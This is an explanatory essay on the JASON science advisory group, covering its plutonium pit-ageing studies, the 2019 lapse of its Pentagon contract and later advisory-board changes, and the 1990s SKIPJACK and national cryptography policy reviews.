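The plutonium core of a primary is called a pit. When a plutonium atom decays, it shoots out a particle that disturbs neighbouring atoms and ends up as helium. Scientists worried that after some decades this damage might crack or swell the metal and cause the weapon to fail. The United States had closed its main pit factory in 1989, so how long pits lasted would affect some very large budgets.

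In a defence law for fiscal 2005, Congress required JASON to review research on plutonium ageing at the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) asked JASON six questions, including whether the laboratories were measuring the right properties of plutonium and whether their lifetime estimates were scientifically valid. JASON heard briefings over two years. The evidence came from old underground tests of pits of different ages, computer simulations, and laboratory experiments, including some on plutonium artificially aged by adding a faster-decaying isotope.

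The laboratories can certify a weapon only while its margin, M, is greater than the total uncertainty in the calculation, U. The margin is the amount by which a primary's expected performance exceeds the minimum needed to ignite the secondary. The laboratories therefore defined a pit's lifetime, T, as the age at which M(T) = U(T). If the margin shrinks by a known amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same, then T = (M₀ − U₀) / S, where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. With invented values of 1.2 for M₀, 1.0 for U₀ and 0.002 for S, the pit lasts 100 years. If U₀ is 1.1 instead, it lasts only 50. For this reason, *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) warned that the answer for a weapon with a low margin depends heavily on how analysts treat their errors.

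JASON judged that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", and that the laboratories had a clear way to deal with the rest. It found no sign of the swelling that radiation causes in some reactor materials. It was less sure about the plutonium's strength, because the laboratories had measured it under far gentler conditions than those inside an exploding weapon, so it recommended more experiments.

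NNSA announced the results in November 2006 in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability*, and the public version of the JASON report followed in January 2007. According to the announcement, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006), the laboratories' own estimate was a little lower, at least 85 years for most pits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* immediately used the summary to argue against a proposed replacement warhead, whose supporters had cited doubts about the existing stockpile. It said the finding should make a huge difference to the government's plans but probably would not. For some years, that prediction was too pessimistic. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal* credits JASON with significantly reducing the pressure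 to produce pits on a large scale. But Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* reports that in 2008 the secretaries of defence and energy gave 85 to 100 years as their best estimate of minimum pit life and still concluded that the country had to plan to replace considerable numbers of pits. By 2018 NNSA had adopted a plan to make 80 pits a year.

Congress then asked JASON to look again and estimate minimum and likely lifetimes, according to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022). The request was too broad for a single summer, so NNSA, JASON and congressional staff agreed to begin with a short letter. JASON finished it in November 2019, and NNSA (2020) sent it to Congress the following April.

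The letter gave no estimate of how long pits last. JASON saw no impending problem in the stockpile, but it worried that the computer codes might be unreliable for old pits, and it criticised the laboratories for giving the research too little priority over the previous decade. It also urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible". In the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*, Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland took the letter to mean that nobody yet knew at what age a pit begins to fail. According to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026), NNSA used the brief letter to help justify its production plans.

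Congress ordered a full study in a spending law for fiscal 2024. The unclassified summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) gives no lifetime figure either. JASON reported that the plutonium seems to be ageing slowly and that the changes "do not call into question present weapons performance". It expected updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030. It also recommended establishing the capacity to make pits in case ageing caused problems later.

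The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* presents the study as confirmation that the new pits are really for new warheads. This goes further than JASON, which expressed much confidence only about the weapons' present condition and did not discuss the government's motives in its summary. Nuclear Watch New Mexico also opposes the factories, but its *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* is more careful and quotes the advice to establish production.

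### Why the nuclear advice was stronger

JASON's nuclear work was stronger partly because the questions were easier to answer. The members could ask what a 500-ton explosion would reveal about a particular primary and check their reasoning against decades of measurements, some accurate to within a few per cent. In 1966 nobody knew how many men and how much cargo were moving south, and the barrier did not yet exist. JASON's assessment of the bombing was much better founded than its hopes for the barrier, because the bombing was already under way and the intelligence agencies had been watching it.

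The nuclear studies also had to satisfy people who knew the weapons in detail. In 1995 some of these people helped write the study, including two who had designed primaries and one who had designed secondaries. They could object while the group was still working, and their signatures made the result hard to dismiss as the opinion of professors who had never built a bomb. Military commanders, by contrast, gave their views on the barrier only after the study was finished, when McNamara was already inclined to build it.

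None of this forced officials to follow JASON's advice. Clinton accepted advice that supported a treaty he already wanted, and NNSA went ahead with its pit factories after JASON had estimated that most pits would last a century. But the public summaries let others challenge how the government used the advice. When the senator quoted the testing study selectively in 1995, his colleagues could read the rest. By contrast, Johnson had JASON's findings on the bombing in 1966, but the public did not see them until they were leaked five years later.

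Agencies can withhold even an unclassified summary. SRS Watch, a group that monitors one of the planned pit factories, complained that NNSA was withholding the latest study's summary despite requests from members of Congress. On 15 July 2026, outsiders received a copy of JASON's summary with its title and page numbers, but officials had redacted all the findings under the same exemption for internal deliberations that the Department of Agriculture had used for the crop study. NNSA released the summary's text on 7 August but continued to withhold the full report.

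## How JASON lost its Pentagon contract in 2019 and what followed

### The break with DARPA in 2002

Pentagon offices have dropped JASON twice, in 2002 and in 2019. Late in 2001, DARPA, the research agency that had funded much of JASON's work for 42 years, insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members decided that the candidates did not meet the group's standards and turned them down. DARPA then abruptly cancelled its contract, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002).

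A DARPA spokesperson complained that JASON had too many physicists and could not adjust to the world after the Cold War. Roy Schwitters, a physicist who had joined in 1995, called this "nonsense" and pointed to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers the group had admitted. The complaint had some merit, since half the members were still physicists nine years later. But adding three people to a group of about 50 would hardly have changed the balance, and several members suspected the agency really wanted some control over JASON's agenda. DARPA declined to discuss the dispute, so the public mainly heard JASON's account.

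Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to the leaders of two House panels on 27 March 2002 to ask for money to reinstate JASON. He argued that letting DARPA choose members would compromise the group's objectivity. The Pentagon's office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which oversaw DARPA, signed a new JASON contract in June, according to the Nautilus Institute.

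Steven Koonin, JASON's chairman and the provost of the California Institute of Technology, had expected the new contract to be worth somewhat less than DARPA's $1.5 million. The Department of Energy and some intelligence agencies also paid for their studies through the same Pentagon office, and their contributions would bring JASON's annual budget to about $3.5 million. JASON kept the right to choose its members, but it still depended on that one office to receive the money from all its sponsors.

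### The contract expires

That office's successor, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, still held the contract 17 years later. In November 2018 the Pentagon began arranging the next five-year agreement and invited bids, according to an official whom Aftergood quoted. MITRE submitted its proposal in January 2019, as it had every five years since the early 1990s. The Pentagon promised an answer by 16 March but did not send one. Senior officials turned away people from JASON and MITRE who tried to arrange meetings, according to emails that Reuters reviewed.

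On 28 March, three days before the contract expired, Sharon Hilton, a contracting officer at Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's purchasing arm, informed MITRE by letter that the department was cancelling the competition for a new standing contract. She wrote that the research and engineering office had expected to need several studies but now needed "only one", so a standing contract did "not make economic sense at this time". The Pentagon instead offered MITRE a contract for a single study, which other agencies would not be able to use.

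The news became public on 9 April. Jim Cooper, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear weapons, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of NNSA, whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the JASON contract. She replied that she knew "something was going on" and had asked her staff to find out more. Science magazine published the story the same day.

Heather Babb, a Pentagon spokeswoman, denied that the research office had terminated its contract with MITRE. This was literally true, because the standing contract had expired. One order under it, for managing the programme, remained in force until 30 April. Babb said the office would have no active contract with MITRE for JASON after that date. MITRE said more directly, in a statement quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, that it was ending its support for JASON,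 as Hilton's letter had instructed.

In late April JASON's members were preparing for a spring meeting that looked likely to be their last. Ellen Williams, the group's vice-chair, warned of a "very real chance" that JASON would effectively disband soon afterwards, although she said high-level officials across the government had indicated they wanted to extend the contract for a year, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon's Independent Science Research Group, the Jasons, Is Set to Disband* (2019).

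NNSA offered to take responsibility for the programme and needed only the signature of Michael Griffin, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, but he refused to sign, according to Reuters. NNSA went ahead without him. On 25 April it agreed to keep JASON funded at least until January, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. It had already posted its own solicitation for the work. NNSA explained that it and other agencies had critical national security studies under way or planned with JASON, and that a gap in the contract could harm them. Its eight-month contract with MITRE followed in June.

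On 3 May, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives wrote to the Acting Secretary of Defense. They welcomed NNSA's help but argued that "a permanent solution must be found" (Aftergood 2019, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*). They suggested three possible sponsors for JASON: Griffin's office, another Pentagon office such as Acquisition and Sustainment, or NNSA. Aftergood thought it would be pointless to force Griffin's office to keep sponsoring a group it had no interest in.

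Congress reached a similar conclusion, though in the summer it was still unclear whether the Republican-controlled Senate would agree to a new Pentagon sponsor. In the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress directed the department to reach an "arrangement" with JASON for national security studies. According to FAS, the negotiators who settled the final text expected the arrangement to resemble the earlier contracts, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment was to manage it. The act also called for two JASON studies, one of electronic warfare programmes and the other of options for replacing the W78 nuclear warhead.

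### How one office stopped everyone's studies

The other agencies all ordered their JASON studies through the Pentagon's standing contract with MITRE, and could do so only while it was in force. None of them had decided to drop JASON, but when Griffin's office let the contract expire, NNSA had no ready way to order studies, though it still had questions for JASON and money to fund the work.

JASON was working on three studies for NNSA, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*. They covered the cyber security of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium. The first two had little to do with the needs of a Pentagon research office, and Congress wanted the plutonium study.

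The single study on offer would not have kept JASON running either. A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that the group needed 10 to 15 studies a year to operate. MITRE has to maintain a secure site, manage members' clearances and organise meetings however few studies agencies order. At about $500,000, one study would have covered roughly 6 per cent of the programme's annual cost of about $8 million.

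JASON does most of its work in one summer session, so a contract gap of a few months in the spring could easily have delayed sponsors' studies by a year. NNSA acted quickly enough to prevent this, and in 2019 JASON completed studies for NNSA, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, among others.

The episode also showed that another agency could set up a contract for JASON. NNSA did so in about two months, but it had unusually strong reasons to try. It had studies waiting, a long history with the group and a director willing to say in Congress that she valued its reports. A department that orders one JASON study every few years would probably have gone without the study.

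### Money or missile defence

The Pentagon gave only an economic reason. Babb told Defense News that the research office's requirements had changed and that ending the open-ended contract would help the department get "full value from every taxpayer dollar". She said the department might still order individual studies, possibly including one on electronic warfare. Hilton's letter and several official statements support this, so there is no serious doubt that economics was the department's formal reason.

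The economic argument is weak. Williams called it "ridiculous", because the Pentagon paid only for the studies it ordered and other agencies paid for theirs. If the research office wanted one study, it could have ordered one and let the others continue. The Pentagon also requested $9 billion more for research and engineering that year than the year before. The argument also doesn't explain why Griffin refused to let NNSA take over the programme, which would have relieved his office of it entirely. He may have had legal or administrative objections, but he declined to comment.

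Some of JASON's supporters suspected that Griffin wanted to get rid of a critic. Griffin was an outspoken advocate of space-based missile defence and had played a central role in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for weapons in orbit. JASON had long been sceptical of such systems, and in 2010 it had found weaknesses in how the Missile Defense Agency tested its technology. On 12 March 2019, about two weeks before Hilton's letter, the Pentagon created a Space Development Agency under Griffin's direction. People who knew JASON's schedule told Reuters that it had planned a study of space-based defence for that summer.

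This circumstantial evidence shows that Griffin had a possible motive and that the cancellation came at a convenient time for him, but not that he acted for that reason. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said he was frustrated at being held back by "what he sees as silly objections", but this was an outside critic's view of his thinking. Reuters also pointed to a 2008 JASON study of high-frequency gravitational waves, which described one calculation as "ridiculous" and another conclusion as "particularly inept". The study is good evidence that JASON can be rude, but it has little bearing on whether Griffin objected to JASON's views on missile defence. The office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsored it, and it covered, among other subjects, the detection of hidden activities such as underground nuclear tests.

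People closer to the programme were more cautious. The official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know why the Pentagon had cancelled it. Russell Hemley, JASON's chair, would not blame the administration's attitude to science and spoke of the group's "remarkable stability" under different governments. JASON was looking for a sponsor at the time, so he had good reason to be tactful.

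Griffin's office may also have thought that JASON was not worth the trouble. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, told Defense News that cutting off sensitive scientific expertise was a problem, but she also wanted to know who had used the panel and whether its work had been useful. She said the government has dozens of advisory bodies that vary widely in value. A former intelligence official had come across only one JASON study in more than ten years, thought its findings "didn't really represent reality", and doubted that the cancellation had a sinister motive.

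Supporters answered with examples of money saved. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms control adviser, had once spent $20,000 on a JASON review of a proposed "hafnium bomb", which its backers claimed could pack the power of a small atomic bomb into something the size of a hand grenade. JASON found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the programme. Zimmerman estimated that this saved at least tens of millions of dollars, far more than JASON's budget for the year, according to POGO. Supporters naturally pick their best case, so the example does not show that the average study is worth its price, but a panel that costs $8 million a year needs few such successes to pay for itself.

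The stated reason explains why Griffin's office wanted fewer studies but not why it made things so difficult for other agencies. Hostility to JASON's views on missile defence would explain both, as would indifference combined with a dislike of outside interference. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

### The contract since 2021

In early 2021 the Pentagon signed a new standing contract with MITRE, the only bidder. According to the award notice, which Defense Daily reprinted, the contract was worth up to $46,980,753 and was meant to support JASON for the Acquisition and Sustainment office, as Congress had intended. The notice gave 30 September 2026 as the expected completion date.

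The contract's ceiling also became a constraint. It applies to all orders combined, so agencies can reach it even when each still has money for its own studies. By March 2026 they had used 98 per cent of it, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts. HigherGov's figures are not entirely consistent, however, because it also lists $52.3 million in total obligations, which is more than the ceiling.

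Agencies could place orders until 31 March 2026, a deadline the Pentagon later extended to 27 August. According to HigherGov, the Pentagon also gave MITRE an order worth up to $7.0 million to manage the programme from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027, and committed $1.6 million of that at the start. A contractor can normally finish an order after the ordering period ends if the agency placed it in time. JASON could therefore have a manager until the end of February 2027 but no way to accept new studies after 27 August 2026.

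The search for a new manager started late. On 21 May 2026 Washington Headquarters Services asked research centres whether they wanted to manage JASON, with replies due by 4 June. That left 12 weeks before the ordering period ended. In the previous cycle the Pentagon had started more than four months before the contract expired. The new manager would have to run an accredited secure facility and handle clearances up to special access programme level, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). Few organisations without such a facility could take this on at short notice.

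As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has awarded the new contract. If it has neither done so nor extended the old one again, agencies have been unable to order new JASON studies through the Pentagon since the end of August. That would put them in much the same position as in April 2019, except that a management order is now keeping the organisation running.

It is also unclear which Pentagon office is in charge of the contract. The 2021 award notice names Acquisition and Sustainment, but HigherGov lists Research and Engineering as the awarding agency for both the 2021 contract and the 2026 management order. It also lists the funding office under a name the Pentagon no longer uses. These labels may be outdated, since Washington Headquarters Services does the purchasing. If they are accurate, JASON's contract is back with the office that tried to end it, and the protection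 Congress arranged in 2019 has partly lapsed.

### What happened to appointed boards

The day after Hilton's letter, the Navy abolished a much older panel with far less trouble. A 35-word notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, announced the end of two boards, including the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which had advised the Navy and Marine Corps for 73 years. Two former members of the Navy's panels said officials had told them that Navy Secretary Richard Spencer was frustrated by how many months the groups took to make recommendations. A Navy spokesman said Spencer preferred to consult experts case by case, Reuters reported.

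The complaint may well have been sincere. Robert Gates, Secretary of Defense under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, had also closed a handful of boards. A former defence official said Gates felt that senior officers were losing time rebutting recommendations. But an official who consults experts case by case can choose whom to ask, or ask no one, and no standing group can press him about the answer he got last year.

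In June 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to abolish a third of their advisory committees by the end of September. He eventually wanted no more than 350 across the government, down from about 1,000. Lisa Hershman, the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, said "some boards outlive their mission". Aftergood thought officials objected to the advisers' independence. The order probably didn't cover JASON, because it is not an official committee, but JASON's troubles came during the same campaign.

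JASON survived partly because NNSA was waiting for its studies and had the money to pay for them. Cooper had also raised the end of the Navy's committee at the April hearing, but that committee worked for the Navy and Marine Corps, and the Navy's leadership had decided it could do without it. Having several sponsors did not prevent the cancellation of JASON's contract, but it meant JASON could turn to another sponsor afterwards.

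The Defense Science Board lasted longer, but on 29 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board. The War Department (2026) said that "indecisive overlapping groups" had delayed results, and promised that the combined board would bring "speed and clarity". The Navy had made the same complaint about slow advice seven years earlier. The merger does reduce overlap, but it also gave the department's leaders a chance to write a new charter and choose new members.

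In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for its use of AI that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed. In January 2026, the month of the merger, officials left those principles out of the department's new AI strategy, according to Defense One (2026). The strategy instead calls for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the technology. Nothing suggests that the merger caused this change, but the board no longer existed as a separate body that could object.

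Other appointed boards have continued. The Department of the Air Force named 14 members to its Scientific Advisory Board in July 2026, 82 years after the board's creation. The Air Force Secretary nominated them and the Secretary of War approved them (Smith, 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*). The members come from universities, national laboratories and defence companies such as RTX, and several formerly held senior posts at Lockheed Martin or other contractors. They probably know the Air Force's technology very well, but some work for companies that sell to the government, which most of JASON's professors do not.

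### Project Meridian

The Pentagon has since set up a panel that formally resembles JASON. Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, on 30 September 2026, and the department then chose MITRE to lead it, according to Defense Daily's *Tech Execs, Former Defense Officials Picked For Pentagon's Project Meridian*. Hegseth picked Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds and launches military satellites, to run the project. Musk's co-leaders are Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. The panel has 21 members and is due to deliver a public report of up to 30 pages, with classified annexes, by 28 January 2027.

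On 2 November three watchdog groups, including the Project On Government Oversight, sued to stop it. They argue that the panel is a federal advisory committee and has broken the law by meeting in private without the required notices and records. They also say that 19 of its members come from the private sector and that some could profit from its advice. SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026, according to El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026). The Pentagon had said in October that MITRE, not the co-leaders, was responsible for the analysis and recommendations, and that it had safeguards against conflicts of interest.

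MITRE also manages JASON, but JASON's members choose one another, while the Secretary himself chose Meridian's leaders. If the courts decide that MITRE's involvement exempts Meridian from the law, officials could appoint whomever they like to a secret panel and avoid the usual rules by hiring a contractor to run it. A ruling against the Pentagon would not necessarily threaten JASON's likely exemption, because the judge could base the ruling on Hegseth's control over the project. The panel can keep working during the suit unless a judge orders it to stop.

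## Two cleared reviews of encryption policy in the 1990s

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 President Clinton announced a plan to give Americans strong encryption without stopping the police from tapping criminals' calls. Its main component was the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant device that encrypted communications with a secret cipher called SKIPJACK. The NSA had designed the cipher, and the authorities would hold a copy of every chip's key. The plan applied directly only to federal agencies, but many people predicted that Clipper would dominate the commercial market too, according to Gomes's newspaper report *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (1993).

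Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split between two "escrow agents". The devices encrypted each conversation with a temporary session key. The chip encrypted the session key with its permanent key, added its identification number, and encrypted both with a family key shared by a whole group of chips. It sent the result, called the law enforcement access field (LEAF), along with the message. Police with legal authority to listen could open the LEAF with the family key and send the identification number to the escrow agents. The agents would return the two parts of the permanent key, which would unlock the session key and so the conversation.

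Many people distrusted this arrangement. Some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had built a "trap door" into SKIPJACK, a hidden weakness that would let officials read messages without asking the escrow agents for the keys. Others objected to the government holding keys at all. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the standard, replied that a trap door would be superfluous because the police could get the keys with a court order. That was a reasonable answer about the police, but a trap door would still have been useful to an agency that wanted to listen without a court order.

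### The SKIPJACK review

Clinton had promised to let "respected experts from outside the government" examine the cipher and report publicly on it. NIST invited 11 people, who had to obtain security clearances and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

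The SKIPJACK reviewers met from 21 to 23 June 1993 at a Maryland research centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, JASON's former administrator. SKIPJACK's designer explained the purpose of every feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the team's attempts to break the cipher. The reviewers then worked separately for a few weeks and met again from 19 to 21 July. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), dated 28 July, considered the two general ways of breaking a cipher: trying every key and finding a shortcut.

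SKIPJACK's keys were 80 bits long, so there were 2⁸⁰ possible keys, or more than a trillion trillion. The panel estimated how long various machines would need to try them all.

| Machine | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| One processor of a Cray supercomputer | More than 400 billion years |
| All eight processors, with heavily optimised software | About a billion years |
| A hypothetical machine with 100,000 processors, costing perhaps $50 million | About 4 million years |
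| A hypothetical machine with 1.2 billion special chips, costing $1.2 billion | One year |

The panel also compared SKIPJACK with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used cipher whose design was public. DES keys were 56 bits long, so SKIPJACK had 2²⁴ times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking SKIPJACK to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993. Nobody had shown that they could break DES, so the reviewers saw no significant risk that anyone would break SKIPJACK in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key.

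Shortcuts were much harder to rule out. The panel acknowledged that it did not have the many person-years a full evaluation would take, so it mainly reviewed the NSA's own work. The agency had begun the initial design of SKIPJACK in 1987, using techniques that went back more than 40 years. Dozens of its staff had then tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. The agency had also used some less experienced people, hoping they would think of attacks the experts had overlooked.

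The reviewers added several tests of their own:

- They checked statistically whether the cipher behaved like a random function, and found no correlation between the encrypted output and the key or the original message. One set of tests examined the cipher's cycle structure, according to the *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993).
- They looked for a way in through differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher treats pairs of slightly different messages. They concluded that such an attack would take at least as long as trying every key.
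- They looked for "weak keys", which DES has, and saw no pattern in the design that would produce them. They also tested the key made entirely of zeros and the key made entirely of ones.
- They checked for a symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key, and found that SKIPJACK did not have it.
- They compared SKIPJACK's structure with that of ciphers the NSA used to protect classified information.

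The reviewers concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack on SKIPJACK and that its strength did not depend on keeping its design secret. The government had other reasons for secrecy. Anyone who knew the design could build devices that worked with Clipper devices but did not produce a proper LEAF, and foreign analysts might learn the NSA's methods from it.

This third conclusion was probably the most useful to the public. It meant that publishing the cipher would not endanger the people who used it, so the secrecy protected the government's access and the NSA's techniques. But the panel also said the design "must" remain classified to protect law enforcement and national security. That was partly a judgement about policy, for which five technical experts had no special authority. The government changed its mind within five years and declassified the cipher in 1998.

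### What the reviewers got right and what they left out

The panel's technical verdict has held up fairly well. Since 1998, public analysis has produced attacks on shortened versions of SKIPJACK but no practical break of the full cipher. The reviewers were also right that trying every key would be hopeless for many years. *Slouching towards crypto*, a chapter of Steven Levy's book *Crypto* (2001), reports that in 1998 a team funded by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for $210,000 that decrypted a DES message in less than 24 hours. If testing a SKIPJACK key takes about as much computation as testing a DES key, a machine that could break SKIPJACK as quickly would have cost about $3.5 trillion.

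The DES machine also shows that the panel chose a poor benchmark. Under the reviewers' rule about falling costs, a similar machine would have cost about $2 million in 1993, which a large government could easily have paid. Under the same rule, breaking SKIPJACK would cost the same by 2029, within the period in which they saw no significant risk. Their arithmetic was correct, but they relied too much on the fact that nobody had publicly broken DES.

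The panel deferred its verdict on Clipper as a whole to a final report because parts of the system, particularly the arrangements for key escrow, were still being designed. It said that users' security also depended on how the chips stored their keys, how the escrow agents protected theirs, what the police did with keys after receiving them, and whether someone could take a chip apart and copy it. Tuchman had begun to look at the last of these.

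In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could defeat the key-escrow feature. This did not contradict the panel's findings, because the fault was in the escrow system, not the cipher. The reviewers had been briefed on the LEAF but had postponed judging it. Blaze's finding did weaken one of the two reasons they had given for keeping SKIPJACK secret, which was to prevent people from using strong encryption without escrow. He had found a way around escrow while the cipher was still classified.

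Before the panel reported, critics had complained that its question was too narrow. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security said there were "a million other places" to interfere with messages, including the hardware. His company sold a competing encryption system and had a lot to lose if Clipper succeeded, but he was right that the review covered only part of the system. A favourable report on the cipher could make the whole plan seem safer than anyone had shown it to be.

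The panel's dependence on the NSA gave sceptics another reason for doubt. The statistical tests ran on an NSA computer, and NSA staff helped to program them. SKIPJACK's designer helped the reviewers compare it with the agency's other ciphers. The reviewers said the staff had been forthcoming. They also tried to bring in outside ideas. Denning, for example, worked on tests that took account of suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer. But a review that relied mainly on the NSA's own account of its work was unlikely to satisfy an outsider who suspected the agency of hiding a trap door.

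The panel's membership did not help much either. Kent already knew some of the NSA's secret ciphers, so he could make useful comparisons, but he was not new to the agency's work. Maher was still working on an AT&T telephone that used the Clipper chip while he reviewed its cipher, and his employer would presumably benefit from a favorable report. No evidence suggests that this influenced the panel. NIST could have found someone whose company was not building a product around the chip, but six of the 11 candidates had refused, so it had few people left to choose from.

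The review answered the fear of a trap door reasonably well, but it could not settle whether key escrow was a good idea. The main objection to Clipper was that the government would keep the keys, and even a perfect panel could not have met it. A strong cipher gave people who opposed escrow on principle no reason to change their minds.

### Recruiting the 1996 committee

Congress asked for a broader review in a defence law signed on 30 November 1993, which told the Secretary of Defense to request a study from the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies. The study was to assess how encryption affected national security, law enforcement, business and privacy, and how export controls affected American companies. The National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which Congress had created to identify emerging problems in computer security, had called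 for a national review of encryption policy in 1992.

The Council began looking for members within days. Its study director, Herbert Lin, wanted experts in computing, codebreaking, intelligence, law enforcement, business and privacy. The first call for nominations, Lin's *A Study of National Cryptography Policy* (1993), required every member and associated staff to hold clearances at the "SI/TK" level, which gives access to particularly sensitive intelligence. Lin wrote that some people objected to the use of classified material but that Congress, not the Council, had set this rule.

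Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm and one of the objectors, wrote sarcastically that the government should require clearances because this would exclude many of the biggest names in civilian cryptography. Some, he wrote, were not American citizens, and others would refuse to submit their work to government censorship or did not want to lend legitimacy to an effort they expected to end in regulation. He also thought that secrecy would stifle debate about free speech and privacy. In reply, Lin (1993) repeated that Congress had set the rule, but added that the final report was meant to be unclassified and invited Karn and others to submit evidence.

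Two months later the Council reissued its call. Lin (1994), in *Study of National Cryptography Policy*, wrote that there had been some discussion of a study in which only some members would need clearances. He now wanted to hear from qualified people who would have been reluctant to accept a clearance or undergo the investigation. The rule he had presented as fixed by Congress was evidently negotiable, and the change answered part of Karn's objection.

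The Council eventually appointed 16 members, and 13 received full clearances. The other three declined clearances and did not attend the secret briefings, according to *Slouching towards crypto*. The committee's preface doesn't give their names or reasons. The second call shows that the Council had looked for people unwilling to be cleared, so it probably knew it would lose some good candidates if it required clearances. Clearances were useful because the committee's subject included intelligence collection, and it could hardly judge the agencies' arguments without hearing them.

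Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired the committee. The National Research Council's *Contributors to the NRC Project on National Cryptography Policy* (1996) gives the other members' backgrounds. They included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA; Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general; and Lee Bollinger, a scholar of free speech. Other members were Hellman, whose suggestions Denning had used in the SKIPJACK review, and Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, who had led the advisory board that called for a national review. Many outsiders, including Karn, Blaze, Denning and Kent, supplied views or information.

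Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field. Kent had chaired a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and Denning had served on it. The panel's report was *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* by Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994). Peter Neumann, a computer security specialist, served on both that panel and the 1996 committee. The committee also drew on an unpublished JASON study of encryption and privacy from August 1993.

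The Council's rules barred current federal employees and anyone with a substantial personal financial interest in the outcome. But the committee wanted people who knew the industry. One of them was Ray Ozzie, whose company developed the Lotus Notes software, which could not be exported with its full-strength encryption. In December 1995, while the committee was at work, Lotus filed patents for a partial solution that Ozzie had helped invent. Foreign customers would get longer keys, but the NSA could recover part of each one. The committee said it had discussed its members' potential conflicts and that nobody with a direct and substantial stake had served. That judgment seems too lenient in Ozzie's case, because the committee was advising on the rules that restricted his product.

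### What the secret briefings added

The committee's report was the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Its editors, Dam and Lin (1996), write in the preface that defenders of secret policies often say, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us." This may be true, but it does not reassure people who already suspect that the government is using secrecy to hide bad policies. The committee therefore tried to ask the questions those people would have asked if they had been allowed into the room.

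The cleared members received classified briefings, some of which described the intelligence activities of various countries. Officials need to know which countries are doing what, because they have to deal with friendly and unfriendly governments differently. But the committee was considering long-term policy, for which it was enough to know that the United States would always face both kinds. The members decided that most of the secret details mattered to someone who had to make a particular decision the next day, but had little bearing on why the policy existed or how it should develop.

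All 13 cleared members agreed that Americans could reasonably conduct the debate over encryption policy "on an unclassified basis". The committee's report had neither a secret annex nor a longer secret version. The cleared members offered to answer classified criticisms in a classified setting, so an official who thought the members had missed something could not complain that secrecy prevented a reply.

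The committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld anything, but it gave two reasons for believing that it had heard what mattered. Several members had long experience of secret work with these agencies, and nothing in the briefings contradicted what they knew. The agencies also had a strong incentive to present their best case, since the committee was about to judge their policy.

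The second reason is good evidence that the agencies had no powerful secret argument for controlling encryption. It is much weaker evidence that they disclosed facts that would have hurt their case. If the NSA had privately thought it could cope with widespread encryption, for example, it would have had little reason to tell a committee that was considering whether to relax the controls. Levy later speculated that the agency did come to believe something like this. Any such omission would have made the policy look more necessary than it was, so disclosing the facts would only have strengthened the committee's criticisms.

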